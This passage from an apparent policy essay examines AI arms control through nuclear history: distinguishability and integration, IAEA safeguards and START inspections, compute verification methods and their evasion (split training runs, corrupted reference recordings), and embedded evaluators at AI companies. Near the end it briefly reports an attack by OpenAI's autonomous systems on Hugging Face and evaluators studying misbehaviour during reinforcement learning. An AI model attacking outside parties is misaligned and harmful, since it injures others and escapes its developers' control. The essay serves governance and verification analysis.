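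The arms races that Coe and Vaynman examine, including the Cold War, account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. The trade-off clearly mattered in some very expensive cases, but it is less certain how often it was decisive, because they chose the cases and did not survey every failed negotiation.

### Distinguishability and integration

How severe the trade-off is depends partly on the technology. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, describe technologies along two dimensions. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military uses from civilian ones. It depends on what the equipment looks like, how countries develop it, where they deploy it, and how fast they can convert a civilian version to military use. Integration is how widely a country's armed forces and economy use the technology. Inspectors need to look more closely when distinguishability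 is low, and a close look reveals more unrelated secrets when integration is high.

Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 weapons technologies and every arms-control agreement from 1816 to 2010. Because some of the technologies changed over time, the study has 29 cases.

| | Few uses (low integration) | Many uses (high integration) |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Best prospects: long-range missiles after 1970, satellites before 1970 | Modest prospects: warships, aircraft, tanks, artillery |
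| **Hard to distinguish** | Modest prospects: nuclear material, chemical weapons, long-range rockets before 1970 | Worst prospects: cyber weapons, drones since 2006, biotechnology since 1953, satellites since 1970 |

Civilian and military nuclear technology are hard to tell apart because the same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb. But nuclear technology has few other uses, so inspectors at an enrichment plant learn little about a country's tanks or aircraft. This helps to explain why so many states accepted intrusive inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 1967 West German officials worried that inspectors would steal their nuclear industry's secrets, but they raised no concern about the country's other defences. Inspecting warships, by contrast, would reveal a lot about a navy, but anyone can tell a battleship from a freighter without going aboard.

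Limits are hardest to agree on when a technology is widely used and its military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart. Outsiders can't tell which use they are looking at without a close inspection, and a close inspection exposes too much. Vaynman and Volpe call this the "dead zone". By the late 1970s, for example, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it, and armies and businesses were both coming to depend on satellites. The Soviet Union wanted a ban on anti-satellite weapons to cover the American Space Shuttle. The United States refused but could find no good way to prove that the shuttle was harmless, and three rounds of talks failed. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections might disclose too much about other American systems.

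The Biological Weapons Convention is the only agreement in the dead zone, and its weak verification fits the theory. Still, the dead zone contains only five technologies, and the data set leaves out technologies that improve weapons but aren't weapons themselves, such as electricity and microprocessors. AI most closely resembles these omitted technologies. Vaynman and Volpe say that most of them would also have been in the dead zone, but that states also had little to gain from limiting them. The historical record therefore supports a pessimistic forecast for AI less directly than the table suggests.

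A technology can also become easier to limit over time. Talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, but similar talks succeeded in 1972. Coe and Vaynman credit better spy satellites, while Vaynman and Volpe credit changes that made missiles easier to distinguish from space launchers. In the early 1960s, Soviet missiles and space launchers used the same boosters and pads. By the early 1970s, the missiles sat in silos, while the space launchers were larger and flew from well-known sites. The two explanations are compatible, but for AI the first suggests building better sensors, and the second suggests making the dangerous version look different from the safe one.

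### Where AI falls

Ordinary commercial models belong in the dead zone. The file of weights behind a customer-service chatbot looks like the one behind an intelligence analyst's assistant, and both come from the same kind of training. A user can repurpose a model by typing a new instruction. Dodge and Hochberg describe a model that writes a legal brief in the morning, drafts a phishing campaign at noon and helps design proteins that evening. These models are also highly integrated, since few technologies have spread as widely.

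Vaynman and Volpe also call the obstacles to controlling AI insurmountable. They suggest regulating what states do with AI rather than what they possess, and accept that others could then respond only after the damage is done. But their argument considers only finished systems and the code inside them, not the more visible data centres that train the largest models.

The prospects for arms control vary among military systems. Armed drones were in the dead zone before they had much autonomy, and autonomy makes them even harder to classify because a software update can add it. By contrast, an AI system in a nuclear command network has one narrow job and no civilian equivalent, so the table would place it among the best prospects. Yet no government would let a rival examine that network. Coe and Vaynman explain this case better than the table does because they consider what other secrets an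 inspection could expose. This problem may be one reason the United States and China provided no means of verification when they affirmed human control over nuclear weapons in 2024.

Katzke and Futerman (2024) give the most hopeful assessment in *The Manhattan Trap*. They agree that arms control is unlikely to succeed for AI in general, but make an exception for a project to build superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. They expect such a project to be distinguishable because it would need the very largest data centres, which satellites can see. They also call it weakly integrated because an economy can't depend on an unfinished system. A country could protect military secrets by keeping the project's computers separate from those that run its military AI.

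They add that verification could be far from perfect and still be enough. In their illustration, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each country and a race is worth 1. A country that races alone gets 2, and one that holds back alone gets 0. If p is the chance that the rival holds back, restraint is the better choice when 10p is greater than 2p + (1 − p), which means p must be above 1/9, or about 11%. If racing alone is worth 9 instead of 2, the required confidence rises to 50%. If it is worth more than 10, no amount of confidence is enough, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

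Katzke and Futerman justify the low figure by arguing that even the winner would face a high risk of war, of losing control of the system, and of a domestic coup by whoever commanded it. They are addressing people who already believe that superintelligence would bring decisive military superiority. A government that expects large but ordinary commercial gains might well choose a higher number.

Their description fits a state crash programme, such as the "Manhattan Project-like" effort that a US congressional commission recommended in 2024. It fits less well with how companies build frontier models now. A company aiming at superintelligence and one that wants a better coding assistant would buy the same chips, hire the same engineers and begin much the same training run. According to Dodge and Hochberg, Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of unknown security flaws, including one that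 had been in an operating system for 27 years. Yet Mythos was a general model from a commercial developer, so an inspector looking for a cyber-weapons project would not have found one.

The claim about integration has a similar weakness. An unfinished superintelligence has no users, but companies would develop it with the same chips, staff and training methods they use for products they already sell, so inspectors visiting a data centre could learn commercial secrets. Keeping military computing elsewhere would protect only military secrets.

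A frontier training run is therefore easy to recognise by its size, but its purpose is hard to determine, and the secrets at risk are mostly commercial. In these respects it resembles the chemical industry more than missiles or cyber weapons. An agreement could apply to training runs above a certain size, but it would then cover ordinary commercial models too. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that size would become a less reliable signal if developers learned to spread training across many sites or to use far less computing power.

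### Who owns the technology

Governments also judge a technology by who has it. Washington has worried much less about Taiwan's long dominance in advanced chips than about China's progress. In an Oxford master's thesis, *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, Kot (2025) argues that distinguishability depends not only on the technology but also on how far a country's private firms are subordinate to the state and how closely its civilian and military industries are connected. Where the state has strong control over firms and the industries are closely connected, foreigners assume that any civilian advance will reach the army.

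Kot traces this through American export policy. From the 1990s the United States tried to sell to Chinese civilian buyers while refusing military ones, which seemed feasible when China was freeing private firms from state control. As late as 2020, nearly 98% of the $22.6 billion in American exports to China involving controlled dual-use technology went without a licence. Meanwhile, Xi Jinping was promoting "military-civil fusion", a strategy for bringing civilian technology into the armed forces, and the Communist Party was tightening its hold on business. The number of Chinese organisations the United States had blacklisted for supporting the military rose from 132 in May 2019 to 712 in March 2025. In October 2022 the United States stopped distinguishing between civilian and military buyers of the most advanced chips and restricted sales to the whole country.

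The timing fits Kot's argument but doesn't prove it. As Kot acknowledges, growing fear of China could have produced both the restrictions and the belief that Chinese firms are extensions of the state. The blacklist is also an imperfect measure of military ties. Xiaomi, a phone maker, sued over its place on a separate Pentagon list, and the Pentagon removed the company.

The thesis covers only the American side, but Beijing has similar grounds for suspicion. Kot cites research showing that Chinese strategists modelled military-civil fusion partly on the American defence industry, and the American military's use of Claude is unlikely to reassure them. A treaty that treated "civilian" laboratories more leniently than "military" ones would probably satisfy neither government. A rule covering every data centre above a certain size, whoever owned it, would avoid the argument over which laboratories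 are civilian.

### The uses of the nuclear analogy

AI fits poorly in the nuclear cell of the table, but Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, thinks this does not settle whether nuclear history holds lessons for AI. Hatz searched academic databases, the web, and then reference lists for English-language work that draws on nuclear history or theory to make recommendations about AI. Hatz found 43 studies and sorted them into four problem areas: the early years of a transformative technology, international security strategy, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety regulation.

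Researchers who compare AI to nuclear technology usually point out that both have civilian and military uses, came out of scientific breakthroughs, and could do harm on a global scale. Critics point to AI's civilian uses and private ownership. They add that AI is software, that it changes quickly, and that no event like Hiroshima has created agreement about its danger.

Hatz's main finding is that much of this literature doesn't depend on the two technologies being alike. Some of it borrows concepts, as in one study that combined the logic of nuclear arms races with that of patent races. It found that investing in safety can increase risk, because it encourages developers to release immature systems sooner.

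Other studies draw warnings from nuclear failures. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy in the Baruch Plan, and the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. An AI treaty that froze the current ranking would invite the same response from China. Soviet spies also stole secrets from the Manhattan Project, so a laboratory that relies on a secure lead to give it time for last-minute safety work may no longer have that lead when it needs it.

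The history also widens the range of options people will discuss. For a few years after 1944, serious officials considered handing all dangerous nuclear activities to an international body. The idea failed, but it is a respectable precedent for today's proposals for international control of computing.

This is a fair but limited defence of studying nuclear history. Hatz selected works that set out to draw nuclear lessons and excluded those that discussed the analogy without examining a nuclear case or theory. A sample chosen this way can show how researchers use the analogy, but not whether they would have done better with a different one, such as aviation or finance.

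### The sceptics' case

Dodge and Hochberg, writing for the National Institute for Public Policy, a hawkish American think tank, call applying arms control to AI a category error. They argue that arms control counts and caps weapons, while AI competition is about computing power, chip factories, talent and energy, for which "arms control's machinery was never built". They conclude that the United States should deny China these inputs instead of negotiating over them. They disclose that Claude largely wrote the section containing the category-error argument, from a conversation with one of them.

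The paper correctly notes that no existing inspectorate counts these things, but its alternative depends on some of the same facts as a treaty would. An export ban on chips works only if somebody can track where the chips go, and the paper itself describes servers that reached unauthorised buyers through Singapore. If chips can be tracked well enough to enforce a ban, they can to some extent be counted for a treaty. The important difference is that a ban needs no access to Chinese territory, whereas a treaty probably would. No plausible treaty would cap talent, however.

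Their political objection is harder to answer. They expect China to sign only for advantage and then to cheat, as Germany did after 1919 and the Soviet Union did in the Cold War. Seeking advantage does not in itself rule out an agreement, because two countries can each expect to gain from the same one. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer 2018) identifies advantage as one of three historical purposes of arms control, alongside disarmament and stability, and finds that the Nixon administration combined them in negotiating the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

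Governments do not always respond to the cheating they detect, which is a gap in Coe and Vaynman's theory. Their model assumes that a country will respond to a violation it detects, so good monitoring makes trust unnecessary. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), following the strategist Colin Gray, argues that Washington typically avoids confronting violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process. Germany's disarmament in the 1920s supports this argument. British and French officials believed that their supervision worked, but according to Dodge and Hochberg, the treaty's members knew about later violations and lacked the will to act. An AI agreement could likewise fail despite excellent monitoring if neither government had decided beforehand how to respond to a breach.

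Gray concluded that politics makes meaningful arms control between adversaries impossible. But Vaynman's 2026 book *Enemies in Agreement*, according to New Books Network's summary, argues that the uncertainty created by a change of leader or social unrest sometimes makes agreement possible. Forecasts based on technology alone will miss these opportunities for agreement.

The sceptics are also wrong to assume that nuclear technology, unlike AI, came with a clear line between peaceful and dangerous uses. Governments negotiated that line. In 1955 an American official complained that many countries would soon be able to make large quantities of material "equally useful for peaceful or military purposes". The Baruch Plan would have drawn the line early in the process of making a bomb, around every dangerous activity. The Non-Proliferation Treaty drew it much later, at the weapon itself, and let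 countries make bomb-usable material as long as inspectors could account for it.

That choice had drawbacks. Dodge and Hochberg point out that technology and trained staff from "Atoms for Peace", the American programme for sharing civilian nuclear technology, occasionally ended up in weapons programmes. The choice also relied on a physical constraint that only partly applies to AI. Nobody can make a nuclear bomb without uranium or plutonium, and producing either in bomb-usable form takes large plants. Training a frontier model also takes large facilities, but once the weights exist, they can be copied without building new ones. Negotiators could therefore limit training more easily than the use of finished models.

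## Verification: what inspectors could observe and what they would reveal

Any limit on AI training needs a way to check it, and nuclear history offers two systems that people in AI policy often confuse. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) distinguishes between them. The IAEA uses safeguards to confirm that a state's civilian nuclear programme really is civilian. In arms-control verification, states monitor each other's compliance with agreed limits on weapons or tests.

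The IAEA's inspectors are international civil servants, who mostly visit countries that have promised never to build a bomb. Under START, American and Russian officers inspected each other's missile bases. An AI agreement between Washington and Beijing would be closer to START, although the usual slogan is "an IAEA for AI".

### Safeguards on civilian material

A state under safeguards first declares how much nuclear material it has and where, as Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, describes. Inspectors then visit the declared sites, compare the buildings with the declared layouts, and measure the material to test the operator's books. For each period the books should balance:

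**unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock**

The gap between recorded and measured material is never exactly zero, because instruments are imperfect and material sticks in pipes. The IAEA compares the gap with a "significant quantity", roughly the amount needed for a first bomb, which for plutonium is 8 kilograms. A gap that size would stand out at a small research reactor. But a large reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from used fuel, can handle 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year, so a measurement error of 1% could hide enough for ten bombs.

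Seals and cameras make up for some of this uncertainty. An unbroken seal on a container means nobody has opened it since the last visit, so inspectors do not need to measure the contents again. Cameras record what moves between visits.

These measures do not find a plant that the state never declared. The early safeguards system concentrated on declared sites and repeatedly missed secret ones, according to Baker, and Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite inspections. Governments responded by strengthening the system, notably with the Additional Protocol, an optional agreement that makes it politically easier for inspectors to investigate a suspect site. Inspectors still need to know where to look, and national intelligence agencies give them tips. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, considers this sharing critical even though it creates risks for both sides.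 Even with a tip, only inspectors whom other states see as legitimate can enter a suspected site and settle the matter.

### Inspections between rivals

Under SALT, each superpower relied on its own satellites and other remote sensors. The INF Treaty was the first nuclear disarmament agreement to include inspections, according to the Russian think tank PIR Center (2020). START I went much further, with 12 types of inspection, continuous monitoring of a plant that made mobile missiles, and an exchange of telemetry, the measurements a missile radios back during a test flight. Each government gave the other a list of its missiles, launchers and bases, and inspectors checked samples of it on site.

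Sometimes a visual check was not enough. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* recounts that the INF Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which had an identical first stage. American inspectors therefore spent two decades outside a Russian missile factory, X-raying any container big enough to hold a banned missile, while Russian inspectors watched a plant in Utah, according to *If you can't trust then verify*, an essay on AI verification. The Americans could check whether banned missiles were leaving the factory without seeing how its workers built missiles.

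Test bans depend mainly on remote sensors. An international network of about 300 stations monitors for waves from explosions and samples the air for particles.

Baker finds that the strongest verification system of each type has had no known major failure. That is a good record, but few states tried to cheat under those systems, and the record would not include violations that nobody detected. Uppsala University (2026) reports that nearly 40% of all arms-control agreements operate without any oversight, and calls this a political choice.

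### Three inspections or seven

Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, uses a 1963 dispute over nuclear inspections as a warning for AI. The United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests early that year. Khrushchev had proposed three on-site inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. Seismographs could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit the site of a suspicious tremor, and each visit was also an opportunity to spy. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the only kind that required intrusive inspection, and both countries went on testing underground for more than 25 years.

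Neither number came from seismology. Suppose seismographs record 50 ambiguous tremors in a year, five of them are secret tests, and inspectors choose at random which to visit. Three visits would have a 28% chance of catching at least one test, and seven would have a 55% chance. If better seismographs reduced the ambiguous tremors to 20, still including all five tests, three visits would have a 60% chance. With these invented numbers, better seismographs raise the chance of catching a test more than the four disputed inspections would. But calculation alone can't settle whether 28% or 60% is enough, because that depends on how much a few secret tests would matter and how much a government wants the treaty.

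Politicians could also choose the technical assumptions that suited them. A bomb that explodes in a large enough underground cavity sends out a much weaker signal. Opponents of a ban argued as if this were easy, while supporters stressed how hard it would be to dig the cavity and keep it secret. Daley, who draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, expects the same contest over AI. Negotiators will have to decide the smallest secret training run that inspectors must be able to detect, and with what probability, while opponents of the agreement will be able to describe one more way of evading it.

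### The same steps applied to AI

| Nuclear practice | What inspectors check | AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration | Kilograms of uranium and plutonium, and where they are | A register of advanced chips |
| Satellites | Silos, reactors and enrichment plants | Locating data centres by their power supply and heat |
| Accounting | Changes in stock between visits | Logs of training runs |
| Seals and cameras | Tampering and unrecorded movement | Chips or sensors that attest to how an operator used the hardware |
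| On-site inspection | Whether the site matches the declaration | Visits to data centres |

Chips are easier to account for than plutonium in some ways. They can carry serial numbers, so inspectors could count them without measurement error. The supply chain is also narrow, since a single Dutch company, ASML, builds the machines that pattern every leading-edge chip. But a register would have to start by covering the very large number of chips already in use around the world, and a hidden chip gives off no radiation that would help inspectors find it.

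Large clusters are hard to hide because of the electricity they use. A hundred thousand advanced chips, with their cooling, draw roughly 150 megawatts, as much as a small city. Satellite images can show the substation and the cooling equipment, but not whether the chips are training a new model or running an existing one for customers.

An inspector needs records for that. Daley imagines an agreement under which the United States and China would declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computing. Laboratories and cloud companies would keep tamper-evident logs, and a joint secretariat would compare the logs with the register of chips and ask for access where the two didn't match. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper, adds that developers should give an independent body a cryptographic commitment to every saved version of a model.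 A commitment is a short fingerprint computed from a file. It doesn't reveal the file's contents, but it would no longer match if the developer later altered the file.

Attestation is the most ambitious step. A chip would issue a signed statement about its activity, for example that it had stayed below the limit, without revealing the model or the data.

Baker argued in 2023 that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable difficulties of verifying large-scale AI training would be no worse than those nuclear negotiators had managed. Disclosing the locations of data centres would have precedents, since nearly all states have disclosed where their nuclear energy facilities are, and the superpowers told each other where their nuclear weapons were based. States also let inspectors work physically close to secrets. Baker roughly estimated that the direct cost of inspecting data centres would be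 no higher than the cost states already accept for non-proliferation.

The argument depends heavily on engineers developing affordable ways to check chips without exposing what runs on them, and on governments setting up a limited inspection system early so that they can expand it quickly when they want to. Baker also noted in 2023 that states cared less about AI security than about nuclear weapons and would tolerate less inconvenience for it. That gap has probably narrowed since then.

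### What hardware verification can do in 2026

Some of the engineering now exists as experiments and pilots. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, measured the electric current flowing into a GPU, the type of chip on which most developers train models. The sensor is a coil outside the chip, so inspectors need not trust the chip's software. A detection program learned the normal pattern of current from recordings of permitted work, meaning idling and inference (running a finished model). It flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained training, including training that Kimpson disguised in five ways. When Kimpson alternated hidden training with declared inference, the program detected all 188 episodes, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

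At that rate, 100,000 chips would produce more than 270,000 false alarms a day. Inspectors could probably cope by looking for simultaneous alarms on many chips, since a large run uses thousands at once. The reference recording is a more serious weakness. If the operator secretly trains a model during the recording, the monitor can later miss hidden training without raising any alarm on declared work. Someone the inspecting country trusts would therefore have to supervise the recording, so the sensor reduces the need for inspectors but does not remove it.

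Inspectors could use cryptography to check that a company was serving the model they had approved, but not that its other chips were idle. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a way for a provider to commit to a particular model and then prove that each reply came from it. Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, reports that the system can generate proofs for a 400-billion-parameter model at 110 tokens (word fragments) a second on a single chip.

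A third approach is to rerun a sample of the data centre's calculations. *If you can't trust then verify* explains Cankaya's proposal, which starts from the fact that Washington and Moscow never agreed on a chip design that both could trust. Every answer leaving the data centre would pass through a glass splitter with no electronics, and the inspecting country's computer would record a fingerprint of each one. That country would then pick answers at random, and computers belonging to both sides would repeat the calculations behind them in a sealed room, which only a verdict could leave.

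The number of checks needed is surprisingly small. If a share x of the traffic breaks the rules, n random checks will all come back clean with probability (1 − x)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives:

**x ≈ 3/n**

If 300 checks find no illicit traffic, inspectors can be 95% confident that less than 1% of the traffic is illicit, whatever the size of the data centre. But the checks cover only data that passes through the fibre-optic cables. A training run can continue for a long time without sending answers to anyone outside, and repeating part of it could require the whole data centre.

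Inspectors would find it easier to confirm that chips run only approved models than to confirm that a training run stays within agreed limits. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, warns against putting most of the technical and political effort into the easier task, verifying inference. Inference checks could support a complete pause on training, but an agreement that allowed some training would need checks on the training itself.

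Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes current pilots. Amodo, a hardware firm, is building a recomputation system on one rack of chips. Lucid Computing runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the verification mechanisms and publishes the results, including failures. The trials are small, and Amodo has an interest in the field's success. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, judges in the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification* that the tools aren't ready to deploy. A treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites, and better tools would let the data centres reopen. Baker's technical condition is only partly met, though the remaining work looks more like engineering than a search for a missing principle.

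Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) propose six layers of verification in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* because each method has a gap. An operator who corrupts a reference recording, for instance, might still have to explain an unexpected network log or an employee's disclosure.

### How better monitoring can make agreement harder

Daley starts from Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between transparency and security and argues that in AI the problems make each other worse. A government that fears spying restricts the data it hands over. The missing data leave more doubt about whether it is complying, and opponents of the agreement in the other country use that doubt to demand a stricter standard of proof. Meeting that standard requires more intrusive access, which increases the fear of spying.

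As AI improves, software gets better at spotting hidden training runs, and also at drawing other conclusions from the same inspection records. A series of harmless-looking totals may reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and a pattern of outages may reveal how reliable a country's computing would be in a crisis. Governments also have to consider what a rival's future systems might extract from data the rival stores today.

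A hypothetical example shows how better analysis could make agreement either easier or harder. Suppose inspectors need at least 60 units of data to be confident and the host will release at most 70, so they can agree. Better analysis then lets inspectors manage with 40 units, but it also lets them learn as much from 30 units as they used to learn from 70. If the host therefore lowers its limit to 30, no agreement is possible. If the limit falls only to 60, agreement is easier than before. Daley gives good reasons to expect both figures to fall but no evidence about which will fall faster.

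Daley's loop is a problem for cooperative monitoring much more than for surveillance from outside. Better spy satellites helped make the 1972 missile limits possible, which seems to count against Daley. But a satellite photographs a country whether or not it has signed an agreement, so signing revealed little more. Logs and sensors inside a data centre would exist only because of the agreement.

Daley's remedy is "filterability", which means designing each channel to reveal only whether the host is complying, and letting the host audit what inspectors collected and kept. The X-ray outside the missile factory came fairly close to this. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, gives a more optimistic view of doing it with cryptography. It describes techniques that let one country run an agreed program on its private data and prove to the other that the result is genuine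 without revealing the data. Daley accepts that a good protocol can limit what its own messages reveal. But it cannot stop an intelligence agency from combining those messages with satellite images and data on power consumption and hiring, and Daley calls filterability against a hostile state a conjecture.

Even excellent monitoring requires both governments to want it. Daley assumes that each side values early warning of what the other is doing. But if the side in the lead expected its small advantage to become permanent, it would have no reason to share its training schedule.

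### Secrets that belong to companies

An AI inspection would put trade secrets at risk as well as military secrets. To check that a training run stayed below a limit, inspectors might ask how many chips the operator used, how it connected them, and how busy they were. That information would be valuable to a competitor. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives compute and training information as examples of commercially sensitive material that the company cannot share publicly.

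A government that risks exposing military secrets to inspectors also gets the benefit of the treaty, so it can weigh one against the other. But when an inspection exposes a trade secret, the company bears most of the loss while the whole country shares the benefit. Companies will therefore have reason to lobby against inspections that their governments would accept, and governments that count on those companies for growth may listen.

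More organisations could also use a leading AI laboratory's secrets than could use a missile design. Perhaps only a few governments would buy a stolen missile design, but an inspector who learns how a laboratory organises its training could take a job with a competitor in the same city. A treaty could reduce the damage by requiring every leading firm to disclose the same things to a secretariat with strict rules on its staff's later employment. The problem may be manageable, since chemical companies have accepted inspections under the CWC despite similar worries.

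### What compute monitoring misses

Compute monitoring measures the computing used to train a model, but the capability that a given amount of computing produces keeps changing. Suppose that better methods each year cut the computing needed for a given result to a third. If a treaty sets its threshold at nine units because a dangerous model requires that much, two years later a developer could train the same model with one unit and not have to declare it. Negotiators could keep lowering the threshold, but the rule would then cover more and more ordinary businesses. A threshold on training would also miss abilities that reasoning models can gain by computing for longer when they answer.

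Developers can also split a training run across several sites that exchange results only occasionally. Each site might stay below the limit, and inspectors would have to work out that separate clusters, perhaps in different countries, were training the same model.

Copied weights escape a compute register almost completely, because running a stolen or downloaded model looks like any other inference.

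Current sensors also cannot tell whether a model is drafting a contract or planning a cyberattack. Cankaya's sealed room could in principle be used to examine a sample of the content, but an inspecting government's computer would then be reading customers' conversations. Help Net Security similarly argues that arms-control diplomacy has no method for confirming what an AI model in a military system will do. Arms-control methods developed around physical measurement.

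Daley therefore makes a narrower case for compute monitoring, arguing that it could warn of large training runs but that negotiators would need to revise the indicator as the technology changed.

### An IAEA for AI

OpenAI's leaders suggested in May 2023 that superintelligence would eventually need something like the IAEA, and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, welcomed the idea of such an agency a few weeks later. The model is attractive because the IAEA has a permanent technical staff and most governments accept its findings more readily than they would accept a rival's.

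The IAEA mainly inspects countries that have given up nuclear weapons. It does not count American or Chinese warheads. An AI agency that copied it exactly would inspect countries without frontier models and leave the two leading developers largely alone. Countries accept IAEA inspectors partly because they receive civilian nuclear technology in return. The closest equivalent for AI would be a country that accepts inspection of its data centres in exchange for advanced chips. An IAEA-style agency would suit that bargain much better than it would a limit on the United States and China.

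Other features of nuclear inspection also transfer poorly to AI. Eight kilograms of plutonium is as dangerous now as it was in 1970, but an AI agency would have to keep redefining its significant quantity. The IAEA can report violations to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China could each veto action on an AI violation. Inspectors also rely on tips from national intelligence agencies, and for AI those tips would come mostly from the agencies of the two countries being inspected.

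A joint secretariat of the kind Daley describes seems more promising for those two countries, and it could borrow working methods from the IAEA. The IAEA's history is also somewhat encouraging, since the agency opened in 1957, eleven years before the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and its safeguards expanded from research reactors to all of a state's nuclear facilities.

Panda and McKeon consider politics the main obstacle to strong nuclear verification and expect the same for AI, but they still want technical work to begin before a political opening appears. Nuclear testing provides a precedent. Seismologists from many countries spent two decades testing ideas later used in the monitoring system for the comprehensive test ban, and in 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. American and Chinese engineers could similarly try to fool each other's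 sensors on a single rack of chips without either government committing to limits.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In October and November 2026 the two best-known American developers let outsiders work inside their offices, the nearest thing AI has to resident inspection. Amodei had proposed in September that every frontier company give independent evaluators "employee-like access", and called this the key step for verifying any promise to slow down. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had started with METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. Six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions, but it can require redactions.

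METR soon used its freedom to disagree with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that automates research.

The redactions are a bigger limitation. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was competition with other firms rather than national security: it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to disclose the redactions and give its main conclusions about risk, but outsiders must take much of the supporting evidence on trust.

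OpenAI's programme is narrower, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised employee-like access in September. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the four assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a stay of six weeks. A researcher told NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee who is not on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

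Apollo also faces limits on publishing what it learns in conversation. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms under which Apollo first needs either formal confirmation from OpenAI or independent evidence. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but concludes that it falls short of Altman's promise.

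Even with restricted access, inspectors can see things that outside testing cannot reveal. METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of finished models could not have caught problems like the one behind that summer's attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, an AI company. That problem arose much earlier in development.

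The inspectors outside the Russian missile factory were in a much stronger position than METR. They worked for the rival government, a treaty gave them the right to be there, and Moscow could not send them home without openly violating it. METR has access only at Anthropic's invitation. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because it has too few staff, too many social ties to the company's employees, and no authority that Anthropic could not revoke. Gyges is right about authority, and Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors leaves out the law that gives them theirs. But Gyges's conclusion seems too strong, because the arrangement has already produced a public disagreement, and a company cannot end such an arrangement without some damage to its reputation.

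Beijing would have little reason to accept an American nonprofit's word about an American company, so these programmes cannot verify a treaty. But they let evaluators and companies work out rules on redaction, interviews and publication that treaty inspectors would also need. Baker found that all the strongest nuclear systems grew out of weaker ones. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that law can constrain frontier development in ways that independent auditors can check. Such a law could give evaluators a right to enter and to publish, so a company could not end the arrangement after an unwelcome report.

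## How quickly a breach must be detected

A legal right of entry helps only if inspectors find a violation before it succeeds. A breakout is a secret or sudden advance past an agreed limit, made before others can respond. The response window is the time another country has to detect a breakout and act before that country can no longer catch up. A shorter window requires faster monitoring, which usually costs more.

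### Timely detection in nuclear safeguards

The IAEA plans its inspections around how much material a bomb needs and how long a state would take to turn that material into bomb parts. It calls the amount the significant quantity. The 2022 edition of its safeguards glossary sets this at 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 75 kilograms of uranium-235 in uranium enriched to less than 20%, which a state would have to enrich further. These amounts allow for material lost in manufacturing.

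The second figure is the conversion time, which the IAEA estimates separately for each form of material. Its detection goals, as the 2001 edition of the IAEA glossary lists them, roughly follow the conversion times:

| Material | Time to make metal bomb components | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days | One month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in unused compounds, such as oxides | 1–3 weeks | One month |
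| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in used reactor fuel | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 3–12 months | One year |

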